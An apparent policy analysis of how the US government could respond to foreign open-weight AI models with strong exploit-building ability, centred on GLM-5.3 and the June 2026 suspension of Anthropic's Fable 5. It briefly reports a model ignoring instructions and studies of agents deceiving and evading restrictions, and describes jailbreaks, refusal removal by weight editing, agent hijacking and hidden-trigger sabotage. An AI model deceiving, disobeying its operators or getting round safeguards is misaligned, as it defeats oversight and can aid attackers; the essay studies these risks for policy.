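# How the US administration could handle dangerous AI capabilities from foreign developers in the domestic market

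## The same capability under two sets of rules

Some AI models can find flaws in widely used software and write exploits, working code that uses those flaws to break into systems. Defenders want this ability as much as attackers do. In 2026 the US government began to treat it as a national security matter and to intervene when American companies released models that had it. Foreign companies also offer capable models to Americans, but the government has much less leverage over them because they mostly operate from abroad and many, especially in China, publish their models for anyone to download.

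On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. It could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. On August 25, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released its model GLM-5.3 online for anyone to download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say the model's skill at building exploits is similar to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders in the spring. They also consider GLM-5.3's safeguards close to meaningless. They work for Anthropic, so they have a commercial interest in these conclusions.

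The comparison is imperfect. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and, by Anthropic's account, was better at exploits than any other model at the time. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. But four months is a short gap, and an order like the one of June 12 could not have recalled GLM-5.3.

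### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the fullest account of the episode, though Anthropic has a stake in it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos, with fewer, to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable past some of its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

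After the government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but that this one was unprecedented in its breadth. It applied to every foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

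Lutnick relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says he did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. Lawyers also dispute whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export.

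Anthropic complied quickly. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script he ran that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. This is only one user's connection, but it gives a fair idea of how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls.

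Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and said the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It also said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process.

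After two weeks of testing, Anthropic had a stronger argument. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order shut off a capability that a Chinese developer was already supplying. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests covered only the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic had also conceded that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually.

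The government saw a bigger danger in the same report. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), its position was that the bypass gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, which would mean the public had access to a model meant for vetted defenders. The administration also held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST body that tests AI models (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the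 letter and said none had to.

Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with the government's. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's evaluation is not public, so outsiders can't really tell which side was right. The weak point in the government's case is that it depends on the bypass giving users abilities they could not get elsewhere, and the only published comparison suggests that it did not.

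Anthropic and the government settled the matter through negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and on June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's figures, but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, and offered the government more testing before future releases. Kessler told the committee that his bureau now had "tools at our disposal" for other companies that do not cooperate.

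All of this required a company that Lutnick could write to and a service that the company could turn off, repair and turn back on.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

An AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion of them. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, make up the whole working model. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run it.

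Fable is a hosted model. Anthropic keeps its weights on computers that it or its partners control, and users send requests to those computers and get answers back without handling the model itself. The company that runs the computers is the host, and it need not be the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. Z.ai has posted them on Hugging Face, the best-known model repository.

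Safeguards are the measures a developer or host takes to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and not all of them carry over when the model's weights are published. Anthropic trains Fable to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks harmful), and keeps customer data for 30 days to detect misuse afterwards. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The classifiers run alongside the model on the provider's machines, and monitoring requires someone who can see the traffic. A person who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets the refusals at most, and can remove those too. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to refuse less while still doing most of its normal work.

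On August 14, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify holding back the weights for two weeks, and it let only chosen security partners use the model in the meantime. It acknowledged that after publication it could not control how people changed or used the model, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. While GLM-5.3 was still a hosted model, Z.ai could have withdrawn it much as Anthropic withdrew Fable, though no US official could have forced it to. Z.ai then released the weights three days before its own deadline. By September 2, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of a smaller version called Flash, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology company noze. These figures don't show how many people have the model or how many copies are in the United States, but they do show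 that after about a week a recall was no longer possible.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as calling the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The article also lists the benefits for users, who can run the model privately, adapt it and pay less, with no provider able to shut it down. That last benefit also makes the model hard to regulate, and June 12 showed why customers would want it.

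The developer's nationality matters less here than it first seems. An American open-weight model would be just as hard to recall, while a Chinese model that stays on its developer's servers can be shut off, but only from China. GLM-5.3 is difficult for the US government because it is both open-weight and Chinese.

It is also likely to happen again. Z.ai published an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, while Fable was still unavailable. CAISI (2026) found its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. AISI (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. By that estimate, holding back an American model gives defenders somewhat under half a year before open-weight models catch up.

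### Four routes to an American user

The simplest way to use a foreign model is through the developer's own app or its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer and its servers are usually outside US jurisdiction, but the US government can act against intermediaries between them and the customer, such as an American app store, a payment company or a US business that has signed a contract with the developer. It can make the service hard to reach from the United States, but only the developer can turn the model off. A French developer is as far outside US jurisdiction as a Chinese one, but the US government can expect the French government to be more receptive to its requests, and the supply-chain rules that apply to "foreign adversaries" cover China and not France.

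When an American company hosts a model, the US government can order it to stop, whoever made the model. The Fable episode suggests that the government could do so within hours, though the host's customers may then move to one abroad. A 2025 case shows both the usefulness and the limits of this control. Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered malware, which analysts link to the Russian group APT28, that contained no ready-made attack code. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) recounts that the malware sent plain-language instructions to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which Hugging Face was running, and got back commands to execute. Hugging Face could in principle have cut off the malware's access, but not if the attackers had run the model on their own machines.

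Hosts and their customers do not always know who developed the model they are using. A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. An order against Z.ai's models by name would have missed it before then. Z.ai also requires any company that sells access to GLM-5.3 and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, to first pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. This contract term lets a Beijing company vet the largest American cloud providers. GLM-5.3 Flash has no such condition.

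A user who downloads a copy of the model becomes its host. The government could make an American repository such as Hugging Face take the files down, which would slow new users but wouldn't affect existing copies or other sites. Users in the United States are also under US jurisdiction, but the authorities would have to find them first. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the organization running the copy becomes responsible for logging, monitoring and access control. A bank will probably take that responsibility seriously, but a criminal won't, and no supplier can switch off the model for either of them.

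Derivatives inside other companies' products are the hardest copies to see. A derivative is a model made by altering or further training another model's weights, often under a new name. Within eight days of GLM-5.3's release, volunteers had posted several compressed versions that need less hardware, and one set had 74,544 downloads. Further training can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to additional training on the same base. Z.ai's license allows derivatives, and it waives the security review for products that only build the model into particular features.

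An American company selling such a product is under US jurisdiction, and the government can order it to swap the model or withdraw the product. But the government has to order each seller separately, and a seller may not know what its supplier's software contains. Fable was inside other companies' products too, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to search their internal tools, automated agents and fallback settings for it. Those products all had to call a server running Fable, so they lost it when Anthropic suspended access, but a derivative of GLM-5.3 can run on its seller's own machines and never contact Z.ai.

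An official who learns of a dangerous foreign model therefore has to establish what it can really do and which of these routes it has taken into the country. The official needs both answers before deciding whether a restriction would do more good than harm, choosing a legal tool that fits the company, and building a record that will hold up in court. Preparing for the copies that no order covers has to start on the first day.

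## Establishing what danger a foreign model poses

A foreign AI model can be dangerous in four ways. It can help people who mean harm, for instance by writing exploits. It can expose its users' data to a foreign government. It can contain hidden behavior or produce insecure work. It can make American companies dependent on a supplier that may be unreliable. Officials have to distinguish these dangers because each needs a different remedy. For example, moving a model onto American servers protects its users' data but does not stop a criminal who runs his own copy.

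| Danger | When the foreign developer runs the model | When a US company runs the weights | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to people who mean harm | Present, though the developer can monitor and block users | Present. The host can monitor its own customers but not people with their own copies | Safeguards at hosts, stronger defenses at likely targets |
| User data reaching a foreign government | Present | Mostly gone | Keeping sensitive data off the developer's service |
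| Hidden behavior or insecure output | Present | Present, because it comes from the weights | Testing, and limits on what the model may touch |
| Commercial dependence | Present. The developer can end the service | Smaller. The copy keeps working, but new versions may not come | Other suppliers, and a plan for switching |

### What American hosting solves

User data is the simplest of the four. Someone who types a question into a Chinese developer's app sends it to that developer's servers. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who spent seven months of 2026 investigating Chinese models, argue that such developers increasingly answer to the Chinese government. But a model's weights can't send data anywhere, because the host controls the software that runs them and its network access. A US company that runs GLM-5.3 on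 its own machines doesn't share its customers' questions with Z.ai unless it chooses to.

Tests of a model's abilities reveal little about what its developer does with customers' data. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested downloaded weights on the center's own servers and never used Z.ai's API. That is a sensible way to test a model, but to find out how Z.ai handles the data its customers send, an official needs to look at contracts, server locations and network traffic.

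Hosting a model in the United States does not fix a problem in its weights. In 2025 CAISI tested three models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, as agents that could use tools such as email on a user's behalf. The testers hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read, an attack known as agent hijacking. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* adds that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. CAISI had run the DeepSeek weights locally, so the models would have the same weakness on an American host. A hijacked agent could leak data from an American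 server to whoever wrote the instructions, even if that person had no link to China.

In the same tests, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. This political slant also remains when someone else hosts the model.

Not every Chinese model has these weaknesses. When CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, none succeeded. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks took longer to break GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models, but less time to break it than the closed American ones. An official who relied on the DeepSeek results would have misjudged GLM-5.2, which was released about a year later.

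Deliberate sabotage is harder to test for than these weaknesses. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. The House committees warn that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is possible, and passing a test can never rule it out, for these models or any others whose training outsiders can't inspect. The practical answer is to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does.

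There is better evidence of models disobeying instructions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. In September Reuters counted at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. However, The Straits Times notes that there was no evidence of these agents escaping their operators' control, whereas American companies had reported such incidents. Without a matching count for American models, the 20 studies are a reason to supervise agents but little reason to single out Chinese ones.

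### How dependence differs from Huawei

The House committees compare Chinese models to the telecom equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees think AI could be worse because derivatives of the models end up in other products under new names. They say state funds and subsidized computing help Chinese developers sell at a loss. They also say new licenses already require some large customers to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

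The comparison is useful but limited. If Beijing cut off access tomorrow, a company that had downloaded GLM-5.3 could keep running it indefinitely. It would lose the next version, which matters a good deal when models improve every few months, and it might need months to move its products to another model. A customer of the developer's own service would be worse off, since the service could stop at once. Customers of hosted American models face the same risk, as Fable's customers discovered in June.

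How much American companies depend on foreign models is partly a question of price, and the official evidence on price conflicts. The committees conclude that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. CAISI found in 2025 that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Cybernews points out that CAISI got this result by comparing the very large DeepSeek V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, a relatively small model from OpenAI. CAISI defended the choice by saying that the two models perform about equally well. But GPT-5-mini is closed, so a company that wants to run and alter its own copy of a model can't use it instead.

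### How well GLM-5.3 builds exploits

Most of the published measurements concern the remaining danger, which is that a model could help people who mean harm, and most of those are about hacking. The main case is GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested it in environments isolated from live systems and published the tests on September 29, 2026.

The first test used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed with the security firm Bugcrowd. It contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Anthropic counted only complete exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company cares about these because its greatest worry about Mythos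 Preview was the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari. That is 12.2% against 13.7%, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

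or 2.3 points. The usual 95% range then runs from GLM-5.3 being about 3 points better to Mythos Preview being about 6 points better. So the test can't tell the two models apart, but it doesn't prove that they are equal either. At the far end of that range Mythos Preview would succeed half as often again as GLM-5.3.

The attempts are probably not independent. Since 410 is ten times 41, Anthropic presumably tested each model ten times on each vulnerability, and a model that fails on a hard one will tend to fail on it again. In the extreme case where all ten attempts at a vulnerability had the same result, there would be only 41 independent observations per model, and the standard error would be about 7.4 points. But both models were tested on the same vulnerabilities, so comparing them one vulnerability at a time would remove some of the noise. An official who wants to rely on "comparable to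 Mythos Preview" should ask Anthropic for both models' results for each vulnerability.

Anthropic's second test, an internal benchmark called Binary Exploitation, tests whether a model can take full control of what a program does next. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, a difference too small to rank the two. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, and neither did two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Since those four models had no successes, luck is not a good explanation for GLM-5.3's four.

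Reports on ExploitBench give very different figures for the same models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* says that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, or about half, with occasional human hints. That figure counts a vulnerability if the model beat it in any of about three tries, while Anthropic's 13.7% is the success rate per try. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, gives credit for partial progress. Z.ai's description of the model says the company ran each task three times and combined everything the model achieved across the three. Z.ai's figures may run slightly high, since it reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and CAISI measured 21.4%.

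ExploitBench also covers only one kind of target. David Brumley of Bugcrowd warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* that success against Chrome doesn't necessarily carry over to a web application. The flaws ExploitBench uses are also publicly known, so a model may have seen some of them in training. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Irregular had seen the same effect in closed models, so memory may inflate all models' scores without changing their ranking much.

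Anthropic's hands-on sessions deserve more attention than their small number suggests. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, which memorization can't easily explain, and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The supervisors were professional security researchers who knew what to ask for, so a beginner might not get nearly as far in 20 minutes.

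A real attack also requires moving through a network after the first break-in. Irregular tested this with 13 simulated attacks modeled on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It got from a foothold in one application to internal services, built alternative connections when it needed them and coordinated work across several machines. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios. The Straits Times cautions that the two sets of scenarios were not identical, but the gap in completion rates is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 is well behind at this kind of task.

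### How much the safeguards help

GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests about as reliably as Anthropic's models do. But a request for an exploit need not look malicious, because defenders ask for the same things. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a stated harmful purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios either.

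Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of trials with simple techniques, the mildest of which only changed how the request was worded. None of these worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's staff also altered GLM-5.3's weights, which cut its refusal rate from over 90% to between 2% and 6%, depending on the account, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. According to DonanımHaber, the staff had no earlier experience with the method and spent about $4,400 on computing.

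Most attackers wouldn't have to spend even that, because several developers published altered versions within days of the release. Tom's Hardware finds the result unsurprising because altered open-weight models are common on Hugging Face. Running the full model at a useful speed still takes a lot of computing power, which rules out some attackers but not those who can rent it.

Z.ai describes its safety work differently. Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai says these measures can tell harmful activity from legitimate uses such as fixing bugs or authorized testing. It also argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. This argument has some merit. But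 of the safety measures, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and Anthropic removed those refusals.

The work still improved on earlier Chinese releases. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests when testers used public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12% for American models. Better refusals make casual misuse harder and protect people who use the model through a host, but they do little against anyone prepared to download an altered version.

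### Matching Mythos and trailing by four months

On September 17, CAISI published the assessment behind the estimate of a four-month lag. In it, CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, published twelve days later, sounds more alarming.

The two findings are consistent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring, roughly four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and by August the American companies had stronger models such as Mythos 5. A model that matched Mythos Preview in late August was therefore about four months behind. Anthropic said that its results broadly matched CAISI's.

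The two organizations also measured different things. Anthropic tested the ability to build exploits, while CAISI combined results from several cyber benchmarks. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI did this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's capability from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, the stronger one should solve about 91%. CAISI can then look up when an American model first reached the same score. This combined score can hide that a model matches American ones on one skill but is far behind on another.

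The best Chinese open-weight models seem to be closest to American ones on single tasks and further behind on running a whole attack. AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap was for GLM-5.2, and the range comes from two kinds of test. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. Consistent with this, GLM-5.3 did poorly compared with GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's scenarios. Z.ai itself acknowledges, according to KrASIA, that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

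All the organizations publishing these numbers have their own interests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Z.ai wants customers to think its models are strong and safe. It claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but when CAISI tested the model on a private benchmark that it could not have seen in training, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

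Anthropic's main finding is reasonably credible despite the company's interest in the result. ExploitBench and the weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. CAISI reached a similar conclusion, and Z.ai considered the model risky enough to hold back for a time. The Binary Exploitation result and the hands-on sessions are harder for outsiders to check, so an official should ask CAISI to repeat them before relying on them.

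### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what other available models already allow. Even a capable model may pose little marginal risk, because if an attacker could do the same damage with another model, removing the first one achieves little. In June, Anthropic defended Fable on this ground by showing that other models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The comparison looks worse for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says scored 54% on ExploitBench. CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, and later 32% for Kimi K3. Even if Z.ai's figure is a few points too high, GLM-5.3 was a large step up from any earlier open-weight model, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the public could already use.

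These scores probably understate how much difference GLM-5.3 makes to a criminal. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The four-month gap is also based partly on American systems that only vetted customers can use. A criminal who can't pass the vetting has to choose between a filtered, monitored American model and an unmonitored copy of GLM-5.3, which may well be the best model available to him.

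Saxe made a version of this argument about the previous model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He says no single task holds back most cybercrime. An assistant that criminals can run privately and use at many stages could therefore change cybercrime more than a model that is brilliant at writing exploits but whose owner monitors its use. He imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with little supervision.

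There is good reason to doubt that the effect will be dramatic, since high benchmark scores don't turn directly into attacks. Epoch AI discusses the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its release. That is limited evidence, because OpenAI could monitor and block GPT-5.5's users. In CAISI's tests, the model was also far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though slightly ahead on hacking puzzles.

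A small test by the security firm Hacktron supports the more cautious view of GLM-5.3. Hacktron's *php2shell* describes giving five models a working exploit for PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and asking them to adapt it to a realistic server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three hours and 28 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours. GLM-5.3 got its code to run locally but had not broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed at the first step. A single task is weak evidence of how the models perform on average, but adapting a published exploit to a particular victim is what an ordinary attacker needs to do.

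Hacktron also noted that the PHP flaws had done little damage. Attackers scanned for vulnerable servers and tried to break in, but by late October there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale exploitation. One of its explanations is that stolen data is hard to sell and criminals risk prison. A model that makes the technical work easier doesn't remove those obstacles.

On this evidence, GLM-5.3 probably gives the most help to criminals who have some skill and can rent computing power but lack an expert exploit writer. It gives less help to states that already employ such experts, and how much it helps beginners is unclear. Once another developer publishes an equally capable model, removing access to GLM-5.3 will make little difference, even though the danger from open-weight models as a group will have grown.

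### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the break-ins an early warning. It cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese AI tool built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. A DeepSeek model powered the tool.

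If the reports are right, an attacker chose a Chinese model to help breach the banks and succeeded, which is evidence that no benchmark can provide. But the attacker may not have needed the model. To work out the marginal risk, investigators would have to establish what the model did, what the attacker did by hand, and whether the banks had weaknesses that an ordinary criminal could have exploited without AI.

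They would also have to ask what the attacker would have used instead. DeepSeek's models were not the strongest available. V4.1 Flash failed all of Anthropic's binary tasks, and CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve about 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 39% for GLM-5.2 and 70% for GPT-5.5. If the tool worked with other models, the attacker could have switched to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and probably lost nothing. In that case, the marginal risk of the DeepSeek model was close to zero, and blocking it alone would not have protected the banks.

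The marginal risk of open-weight models as a group could still have been high. An American provider monitoring its traffic might have noticed someone attacking several banks in the same week and closed the account, but a person running a downloaded model has no provider to do this. The case therefore gives officials more reason to worry about unmonitored use in general than to single out DeepSeek, and it supports that worry only if the model did an important part of the work.

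### Biological risk

Much less is known about whether foreign open-weight models could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and other models a set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American ones, and in greater detail. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

The test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A confident, detailed but wrong answer would count against the safeguards, even though it might set a would-be attacker back by months. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 covered cyber abilities, so it doesn't show whether these answers were correct.

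Some indirect evidence suggests the answers might be good. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, close to Mythos Preview's 93%. The gap was wider on harder olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 83%. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 kept about the same general scientific ability after it stopped refusing. An attacker could therefore have a knowledgeable model that rarely refuses.

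But answering exam questions is very different from growing and handling a dangerous organism, which depends largely on equipment, materials and practical skill. A more informative study would give one group of people an unrestricted model and another group ordinary search tools, then compare how well they do at harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. It would also have to include the best American models with their safeguards on, since the public can already use them. Until someone runs such a study on current open-weight models, an official can fairly say that the Chinese models tested so far refuse too little, but can't say how much danger this adds.

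## Finding where foreign models are used

No one keeps a list of the American companies that run foreign models, and one would be hard to compile because people can download open-weight models without signing a contract or paying anyone, whereas using a developer's own service leaves records such as contracts, invoices and network traffic. Hugging Face lets people download most models without an account, and it can't see what they do with the files afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, though both run Chinese models.

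A product's name may not reveal the underlying model either. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. It disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). This became public because an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a company whose programmers used Composer 2 could have told an official in good faith that it ran no Chinese models.

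### What the adoption figures count

Downloads are the easiest thing to count. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading model repository over the preceding year, according to the House committees that investigated them. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, and Chinese labs made seven of the site's ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025, according to longform.social's summary of *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

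Download and derivative counts don't measure use. An automated testing system may fetch the same files hundreds of times, while a bank can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Many people download a model, try it briefly and never use it again. Repositories also serve the whole world, so a model's share of downloads doesn't measure its share of American use. The count of derivatives depends largely on uploaders saying which model they started from, and it doesn't show whether anyone runs the result.

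Traffic through model marketplaces is a closer measure of real use. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.) Chinese models therefore received between 30% and 60% of these requests. In October, the three most popular models on the service were all Chinese.

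But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and switch between them, often to save money. Its data leaves out companies that contract directly with OpenAI and companies that run Qwen on their own machines. So the figure could be too high or too low for the economy as a whole.

Counting money instead of tokens gives a very different picture. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Suppose, to take the extreme case, that cheap open-weight models handle 60% of tokens and models 30 times as expensive handle the rest. The cheap models' share of spending is then

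0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 30) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. The committees warn that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are, mainly because self-hosted copies never appear in the billing records. The price gap pushes the figure down further.

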